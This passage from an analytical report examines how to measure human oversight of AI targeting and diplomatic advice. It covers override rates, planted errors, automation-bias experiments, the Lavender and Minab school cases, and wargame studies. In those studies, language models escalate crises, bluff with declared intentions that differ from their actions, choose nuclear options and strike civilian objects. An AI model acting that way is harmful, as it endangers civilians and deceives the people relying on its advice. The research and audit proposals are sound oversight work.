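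Suppose reviewers reject 40 of 1,000 recommendations, and that 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. All three of these outcomes are possible:

| Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations approved | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 4% |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 4% |
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 4% |

The reviewers in the top row catch 80% of the errors, while those in the bottom row catch none and reject 40 good recommendations. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight either. For example, a reviewer who moves every start time by ten minutes will have an override rate of 100%. The paper advises also looking at the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spent and individual cases.

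*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative AI in software development and security, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all. That is reasonable over a long run of recommendations but too harsh over a short one. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a careful reviewer has about an 82% chance of finding nothing to reject in 200.

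In war and diplomacy the error rate is often unknown, because the truth comes out late or never. The practical solution is to plant errors, which the same paper calls seeding faults. If organisers mix 20 known errors into the queue and the reviewers catch 16, the catch rate is 80%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The organisers must also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject, since anyone who rejects everything will catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this count a basic requirement for any test of how well people use AI.

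Airports already do something similar with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A military version would need more care because a planted target that nobody caught could end in a real strike, so exercises are the safest place to try it. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Most reviewers would notice a tank depot in the middle of a lake, so a better test would be a building still listed as a warehouse that became a clinic last year, which most would miss.

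Even a perfect catch rate covers only the recommendations that reach the reviewer. It would not reveal that the software had left out the crossing, or that a commander had rejected every AI plan but kept the AI's criterion.

### Dividing the time by the decisions

If people had too little time to re-examine the AI's work, they can't have done so properly. The average time available for each decision is the reviewers' combined time on duty divided by the number of decisions.

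*Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, a Pentagon news article by Lopez, quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One reviewer working all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Twenty reviewers sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes per target, or about 14 if they worked twelve-hour shifts with half on duty at a time. The public doesn't know how many people reviewed these targets. Twenty is plausible for a small team, since CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives roughly that size for the targeting cell in the Army's exercises with Maven.

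Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on the task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs, which an army could measure in exercises. If checking a building properly takes two hours, 29 minutes is too short even for a conscientious reviewer. If it takes ten minutes, the reviewer had time but may have spent it on something else, so the comparison can rule out re-examination but cannot prove that it happened. The comparison also requires records of when each target arrived, because an average of 29 minutes could include a rush in which 200 targets arrived within an hour.

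Targets prepared before the war weaken the inference much more. Caine also spoke of "hundreds of preplanned targets" and said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning. If people had fully reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets before the first strike, the same 20 reviewers, working around the clock, would have had 144 minutes for each of the remaining 200. Without knowing how many targets the staff had already reviewed, one can't infer from the first day's total that anyone rushed.

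But preparation doesn't guarantee that the review was sound. A file can go out of date. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the school's site had changed but the military had not updated its record. Planners may also have relied on AI when they prepared the targets, and a count of strikes doesn't show how long they spent checking its work.

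Later weeks may be more informative, because forces had presumably used up many of the prepared targets by then. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which would give 20 reviewers 58 to 96 minutes per target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. It also cites a statement by the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, that AI had reduced work that took hours or days to seconds. His statement describes how fast the system processes information. It would be alarming if people also checked the results in seconds, but the statement doesn't show whether they did.

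### Reconstructing the reasons

A more demanding test is to choose some approved decisions and see whether any person can explain them from the evidence. If a plan crosses a river at a ford instead of a bridge, an examiner might ask why, which reports show that vehicles can cross the ford, and what new fact would favour the bridge. The officer answering may consult the file but not the AI. If software ranked the options, a good answer would include the weights it used.

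The examiner looks for a step that nobody can explain. No single person has to explain every step, since ordinary staff work also divides the checking. But if every officer can describe the conclusion and none knows why the system treated two conflicting reports as one, nobody re-examined that step.

To distinguish a joint decision from ordinary staff work, the staff has to keep the original evidence, the assumptions, the model version, and notes people wrote before approval. Notes written afterwards are much weaker evidence because people are good at inventing reasons. An officer can read an AI's fluent justification and repeat it convincingly without having checked any of it. The AI's own reasoning trace may not help, because the Pentagon can't assume that it faithfully reflects how the AI reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to require that such traces be faithful.

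Evidence that people could reconstruct a decision does not show that they did so in time. A lawyer who works through a treaty clause a week after the signing may find it sound, but the clause was still a joint decision when the minister signed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This gives better evidence, including a direct estimate of the AI's influence on the final choice, because an examiner can count how often reviewers changed their answers. But it also makes reviewers think for themselves, so it may turn what would have been a joint decision into ordinary staff work. An army that does this only during inspections will therefore overestimate how much independent judgement its reviewers usually exercise.

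### Comparing mistakes across staffs

Staff officers make different mistakes. One overestimates the enemy, another forgets about fuel, and a third trusts old maps. If they all rely on the same model, their mistakes may begin to coincide, which can reveal the AI's influence even when each decision looks reasonable by itself.

Suppose three officers independently judge whether a ford is passable, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the commander follows the majority. The majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. Then all three start accepting the answer of a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Each officer now makes half as many mistakes, so a headquarters that tracked only individual accuracy would record an improvement, but the majority is wrong in 5% of cases, nearly twice as often as before.

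To run the test, an army needs each officer's separate answers to many problems with known solutions, preferably from both before and after the system arrived. It also needs to account for difficulty, because everyone may get a problem wrong even without the AI if, for example, fog hides the far bank. Officers who attended the same staff college and read the same doctrine also share blind spots. The best evidence would be an increase in identical mistakes on problems of similar difficulty, especially if the AI gives the same wrong answer when tested alone.

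Pozniak and Sania argue that secrecy makes it hard to know how far governments depend on the same few models. But CSIS quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as admitting that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified systems. He promised that this would not happen again, and other companies have since agreed to supply models. His remark shows that the conditions for shared mistakes existed, but not that staffs made such mistakes.

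### Israel's Lavender system

A dispute from 2024 shows why these records matter. That April the Israel-based magazine +972, citing interviews with Israeli military insiders, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the summary in Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang's review, the system scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence staff checked samples of its list for two weeks and stopped after finding it about 90% accurate. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source says that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure that it was a man.

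The IDF denies this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Confirming that someone is male doesn't test whether he is a militant. So if the +972 sources are right, these were joint decisions wherever the software's selection responded to what officers asked of it. Checking sex alone could still produce a respectable-looking override rate. At the reported error rate, 100 of every 1,000 marked people would be wrongly marked. If ten of those 100 were women, reviewers would reject ten names, an override rate of 1%, and approve the other 90 errors.

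The time calculation would not have revealed the problem. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite official Israeli figures of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, about 429 a day. Twenty reviewers would have had 67 minutes for each. The total includes targets unrelated to Lavender, but it shows that an outsider could calculate over an hour per target when reviewers actually spent 20 seconds.

If the army is right, analysts were doing ordinary staff work with a database. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a directive can require checks that officers skip under pressure. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) for the possibility that the army built Lavender to store intelligence but used it in practice to validate targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without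 access to the army's systems. The times of approvals, the reasons for rejections and analysts' notes on the raw intelligence would do much to settle the matter.

### Human aides also frame options

The strongest objection to drawing this distinction is that human aides would fail many of the same tests. A trusted chief of staff also filters the options and goes largely unchecked, and some decisions would have been different under another chief of staff. It is therefore unclear why a decision should count as a special kind when software does the same.

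Tests of an AI system's influence on decisions would show that its use differs from ordinary staff work in a way that matters only if someone ran the same tests on human aides for comparison. Repeating decisions without the AI system would reveal its influence, but repeating them without a particular aide would reveal influence too, perhaps more than most AI systems have. Tracing options to their sources would show only that one came from a major and another from a model. Commanders probably seldom override either aides or AI systems.

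Three of the tests could still show a difference. The most useful is reconstructing the reasons for a decision. When a chief of staff drops an option, at least one person has considered it and can answer questions about it, even if the answers are poor, whereas there may be nobody to ask when software drops it. Measuring time also helps if it covers everyone who worked on the decision and not just the commander. A human staff that produces three plans has spent hours with the evidence, which gives its members a chance to notice that something is wrong. Nobody has that chance if software writes the plans in eight seconds and a reviewer reads them for two minutes.

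A model's mistake can affect many more units at once than an aide's. Suppose 50 brigades each have an aide who independently misses the signs of a flood 10% of the time. On average, five brigades will plan to cross a flooding river, and the other 45 may warn them. If all 50 rely on one model with the same failure rate, the average is still five, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 will plan to cross and a 90% chance that none will.

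These differences do not always exist. An aide may have copied the plan from an old file, left for another post, or learned the same mistake as everyone else at staff college. A headquarters may log its software so thoroughly that the software's reasoning is easier to check than a tired officer's. In those cases the objection holds in practice, and the human contribution deserves as much suspicion as the AI's.

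### How little anyone has measured

Hardly anyone has published tests of this kind on real military or diplomatic decisions. In foreign policy, Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 relevant papers. Another 401 came close to qualifying, many of them on cyber operations or bargaining in general.

The screen may have missed some relevant papers. Pozniak and Sania audited 500 of the records their search had excluded and found no relevant papers. But even if those 500 were a random sample, up to about 0.6% of the more than 78,000 excluded records could still be relevant, which would be over 400 papers. The count of 12 is therefore uncertain, though the field would still be tiny if the true number were ten times higher.

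Besides the seven game-based papers, Pozniak and Sania class five as evaluations of real-world statecraft. Of these, one sets out safety considerations for military decision-support systems, two examine how language models behave in wargames and simulated crises, one tests models for bias about disputed territory, and one studies how AI agents weigh interests against ethics. None measures how access to AI changes officials' decisions. Pozniak and Sania call for such a test, comparing people alone, models alone and people working with models.

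Outside their 12 papers, the Air Force's DASH sprints and the online experiment on humanitarian negotiation come closer, but neither set of published results shows how AI would change a commander's or diplomat's decisions. Even basic facts about systems already in use are not public. Shabibi notes that the number of American strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the Iran war.

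Several of the tests are also harder to apply in diplomacy because they depend on knowing the right answer, and nobody can say for certain whether a government would have accepted a different offer. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge the criticism that benchmarks may oversimplify contested political judgements. They propose testing smaller tasks instead, such as whether a system preserves caveats or flags ambiguous clauses. Planted errors would work well for testing these tasks. A ministry could change one "should" to "shall" in a practice draft, send it through the usual clearances with its AI tools switched on, and see whether anyone noticed.

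## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice and on the advice itself

Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because hardly anyone has tested AI advice in real military or diplomatic decisions. Some researchers give people AI advice on a military task and measure how often they follow it. Others ask language models what a government should do in a crisis and record the answers. Very few experiments have studied people and AI working together on a realistic problem.

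### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three people. Errors in the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to both accidents, as did an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output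 under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to AI advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds a supposed teammate then gave an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

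People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that people who know a little about AI overestimate it. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

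However, some of the advice was right, so switching to it was not necessarily automation bias. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, identifying an average of 2.65 of the five aircraft when guessing would have got 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own guess to a trained system's answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence about who takes AI advice, but weaker evidence about who ignores what they can see for themselves.

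### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These rates appear to include trials in which the advice was right. The estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, whether it was human or AI.

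The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison is doubtful. The cadets' 516 trials are about the number expected if the count included every easier picture with AI advice, and only about half of those should have come with correct advice. If so, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice almost nine times in ten, although they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. More probably, many of the trials counted as rejections were ones in which cadets had already given the correct answer, so they agreed with the advice and had no answer to change.

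The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI had become much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and 72% of those who did were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Cadets are also far less experienced than the officers who command brigades.

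*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tests people in conditions closer to those of a real headquarters. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He adds that giving participants more detailed information closed the gap.

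This study is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends. But, as with override rates, the fact that participants approved fewer strikes does not show that they identified the mistaken ones. It is also unclear whether the extra detail helped participants judge the recommendations or only made the recommendations more persuasive. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

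Such a test also differs from a war in the number of recommendations an officer must judge. In Shereshevsky's own illustration, a human process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. An officer who thinks hard about a few scenarios in an experiment may give much less thought to the fiftieth recommendation of a long shift.

Studies of more senior officers have mostly surveyed their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. A nonlethal purpose, precision, some human control, and international oversight each increased their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. That may be true, but the survey measured stated trust, and people under pressure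 don't always behave as they say they would.

People may catch a smaller share of software's errors as the software becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong about 10% of fords and officers catch 60% of its errors, so 4% of their assessments are wrong. If a better version is wrong about only 5% of fords, but officers trust it more and catch just 10% of its errors, then 4.5% of their assessments are wrong, up from 4%.

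### Pairs compared with the better of the two

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a review that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

This is a demanding comparison. Suppose an officer judges fords correctly 70% of the time, a program 80%, and the officer using the program 76%. The program has helped the officer but would have made fewer mistakes alone, presumably because the officer sometimes overruled it when it was right.

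On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone. They tended to do worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and did significantly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. They also tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better.

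For a military staff, this suggests that AI may be more useful for drafting options than for helping a commander choose among them. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so almost all predate current language models, and few involved war or diplomacy. Most also used tasks with a known right answer, but nobody can calculate whether a commander or a machine would do better when the result depends on what the enemy does next. Even where the machine is clearly more accurate, an army may want a person to check its work for legal or moral reasons, which the comparison doesn't measure.

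### Simulated nations and nuclear crises

Studies of the advice itself began with games in which language models govern countries. The best-known is a 2024 wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design, describes how it works. One model plays eight invented nations, each with its own history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation picks from 27 kinds of action, which range from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another language model works out the consequences and describes the new situation. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

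Rivera and colleagues ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only model that its developer had not trained with human feedback to behave acceptably. A headquarters would not normally use such a model, so its results are weak evidence about the products that armies buy. The other four were ordinary products in 2023 but are now obsolete.

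Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models in longer crises. Each played the leader of a nuclear superpower against the other two models and against a copy of itself, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one to imitate an accident, and disclosed the accident only to that model.

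The models bluffed, and threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model withdrew or gave in to its opponent's demands, even when it was losing, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines strongly affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline.

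Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the numbers are small. The rules may also have encouraged some of the behaviour. Every game produced a winner, which gave the models a reason to avoid concessions that a real government might welcome. Payne calls the deception spontaneous, but the rules required a public signal and a private action on every turn, which at least hinted that the two could differ. The games are still useful evidence that current models can reason fluently about a crisis and escalate it anyway. An officer who reads such fluent reasoning in a briefing could easily assume that the advice is cautious.

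*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined targeting rather than escalation. In 90 simulated conflicts across three regions, all three models tested chose to strike civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. A score for the models' tolerance of civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall infers that an army that chooses a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The simulations had no lawyer to review the target list, as an armed force normally would, so the figures indicate how often such strikes might be proposed but not how many would pass legal review.

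### Advice for real countries

Researchers at CSIS have asked models direct questions instead of having them play games. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with a fixed set of answers. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to WBHM, which counts eight models, GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while the more aggressive models favoured escalation up to 45% of the time. The models also tended to recommend tougher action when advising the United States and Britain than when advising China and Russia.

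In August 2026 CSIS and Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of newer models. It uses 151 scenarios on nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues varied the wording and the country the model was advising, put every version to eight models five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

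The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. They chose nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that included nuclear use or threats ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Restraint in one area didn't predict cooperation in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

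The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asks once cannot know what the other answers would have been. Asking five times takes little effort and would expose much of this inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

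The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take account of them. Still, the United States received some of the most aggressive advice in the 2025 test and the least aggressive in 2026. The models, scenarios and answers all differed between the two tests, so it is hard to say why the result changed. But a ministry that used the 2025 result to correct for its model's tendencies might now be correcting in the wrong direction.

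### Reducing escalation with a prompt

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They ran Mistral 7B, a small model whose developer had done little to make it safe, in Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario and changed either the model's temperature or its instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | n/a |
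| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nations took about six nuclear actions in total across ten games with no changes, and none with the de-escalation instruction. A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, reducing the average score by 8%. None of the changes stopped escalation altogether, and even the best ones left the final-day score at about 60% of its original level.

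Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one game, which can't support so broad a conclusion, as they partly acknowledge in their list of limitations. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always recommended surrender would get an excellent score.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can make a model less cautious as well as more cautious. In some scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change. A staff officer could easily write such a sentence in a real crisis without intending to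 influence the answer.

### Comparing models with people

A model's aggressiveness is hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same position. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had OpenAI models simulate the teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly with the scenario. Payne describes the result more strongly, saying the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. The crisis had no nuclear options, so the study can't show whether experts would have been more restrained than the models in Rivera's or Payne's games.

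In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with groups of American MBA students in four exercises on Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group represented a government or an organisation. In every round it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. The models received the same briefings and options.

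In the first round, models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. That is about what chance would produce, since a random pick from three to six options matches another person's choice 17% to 33% of the time. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as did the students, although the models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation.

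Solopova and colleagues sometimes refer to the students' choices as expert judgement, which overstates their experience. Each role also had only one group of students. Two groups given the same role might have disagreed with each other just as often, so the falling agreement doesn't show that the models were behaving strangely.

### Which models the studies cover

Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish tests of them. The table shows which models each study used.

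| Study | Models | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 70B | Governed eight invented nations |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations | Simulated teams of experts |
| *CFPD-Benchmark*, March 2025 | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2 72B | Chose from fixed answers |
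| Elbaum and Panter, July 2025 | Mistral 7B | Governed eight invented nations |
| Drinkall, 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Directed simulated conflicts |
| Payne, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Led rival nuclear powers |
| Solopova and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3, Qwen 3.5-Plus | Repeated students' exercises |
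| Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B | Chose from fixed answers |

Models newer than those of 2024 also escalated, in Payne's games and in the student exercises. But none of the eight studies covers the more capable models that the leading companies have released since these tests.

OpenAI's 5.2 model appears in all three 2026 studies and can look hawkish or dovish depending on the study. In Payne's games it never gave in to an opponent's demands. In the student exercises it mostly gave cooperative reasons for its choices, which became less severe than those of some rivals. In the nuclear benchmark it agreed to arms-control cooperation 56% of the time, more often than nearly all the other models. A headquarters would learn more from testing the system it uses, with its own prompts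 and documents, on the kind of question its staff asks than from these studies.

### From a model's answer to a staff's decision

In nearly all the studies of models, the model made the decision itself or recommended a single answer that nobody had to act on. In a joint decision, a person can reject the recommendation, so its effect also depends on how that person responds.

How much a model changes a staff's decisions depends on how often the staff adopts its advice. Suppose a staff working alone would choose the more aggressive of two plans in 10% of cases, and a model recommends it in 30%. If the staff adopts the model's advice in a fraction r of cases, whatever the model recommends, it will choose the aggressive plan in 10% × (1 − r) + 30% × r of cases. That is 14% if r is 0.2, and 26% if r is 0.8.

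The model could even make the staff more cautious. Suppose the officers reject every aggressive recommendation and decide those cases themselves, but adopt the model's cautious recommendations a fifth of the time. They will then choose the aggressive plan in 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.8 × 10% = 8.6% of cases, compared with 10% without the model. The Israeli experiments make this selective resistance plausible, since participants were most reluctant to accept the software's information when the expected harm was high. Testing a model alone therefore can't show whether it would make a staff more aggressive or more cautious.

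A weakness of the experiments on people is that most study a person who accepts or rejects one answer, and few study a staff choosing from options an AI has generated. A cadet looking at an aircraft can see all the relevant evidence, but a commander given three of forty possible crossings can't see the rest. The Air Force's DASH sprints and the online test of humanitarian negotiation used more realistic tasks, but they mainly measured the quality of the output, not how closely people checked the AI's contribution.

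Fixed answer choices similarly hide some of the advice that models would give in tests. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, including 14 of the 24 on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Diplomats negotiate mostly about conditional offers, so a test that allows only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" leaves out much of the advice a ministry would want.

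Organisations also affect how much people rely on AI. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army might instruct personnel, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, much as the Patriot crews had settled into using the automatic settings. A test of individuals working alone would not detect this, and they suggest experiments on teams instead. A wargame with real officers couldn't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of war, but it could include the rank, routine and time pressure that determine who checks what.

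### The missing experiment

An experiment on whole staffs could connect the evidence about people with the evidence about models. Jensen and colleagues already call for experts to answer their scenarios and for research on whether models' tendencies alter human decisions. The participants should be serving officers in staffs of five, with a day to plan something like the river crossing and access to all the original reports. The researchers would assign each staff at random to one of four conditions:

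- The staff works without AI.
- An experienced human planner gives the staff three options.
- A current AI system gives the staff three options.
- The staff writes its own options before it sees the AI's.

The experiment includes a human planner to test the objection that a trusted aide can shape a decision as much as software can. The researchers would plant errors in both the planner's and the AI's options, such as a ford marked passable based on a report that a later report contradicts. They would also randomize whether the first option was cautious or aggressive, under orders that allowed both. This would show whether a model's tendency to escalate carries over into officers' decisions.

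Other officers, who didn't know which staffs had used AI, would judge the final plans. They would also judge plans the AI had produced alone, so that the researchers could compare each combination of staff and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Records of which reports each staff opened, and when, would help show whether anyone had gone back to the evidence.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose staffs catch 75% of the errors in the human planner's options and 60% of those in the AI's. If every error were independent, the researchers would need about 150 errors in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a staff's results may be correlated, because one careful officer may catch most of the errors it faces. If each staff faces ten errors and the correlation between its results is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many errors,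 or about 420 errors and 42 staffs per condition. Four conditions would take 168 staffs of five, or 840 officers.

That is fewer than half as many people as in the Israeli experiments, but each would have to give up a day. A foreign ministry could run a smaller version with negotiating briefs, in which the planted error is a confident but wrong claim about what the other side wants.

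## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

The best-documented wartime case involved an accidental error in US military records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The records still listed the building as a military site, and the Maven Smart System reportedly recommended it for attack. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so the public account comes mostly from unnamed officials, who contradict one another on important points.

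### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a March article based on more than a dozen interviews, reports that Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance while US planners prepared for war. AI tools also helped assess each strike afterwards. Anthropic's model Claude powers part of the US version of Maven, although the administration was already replacing it after a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on its use. Admiral Cooper said that humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot. By 11 March his forces had hit 5,500 targets, or roughly 460 a day.

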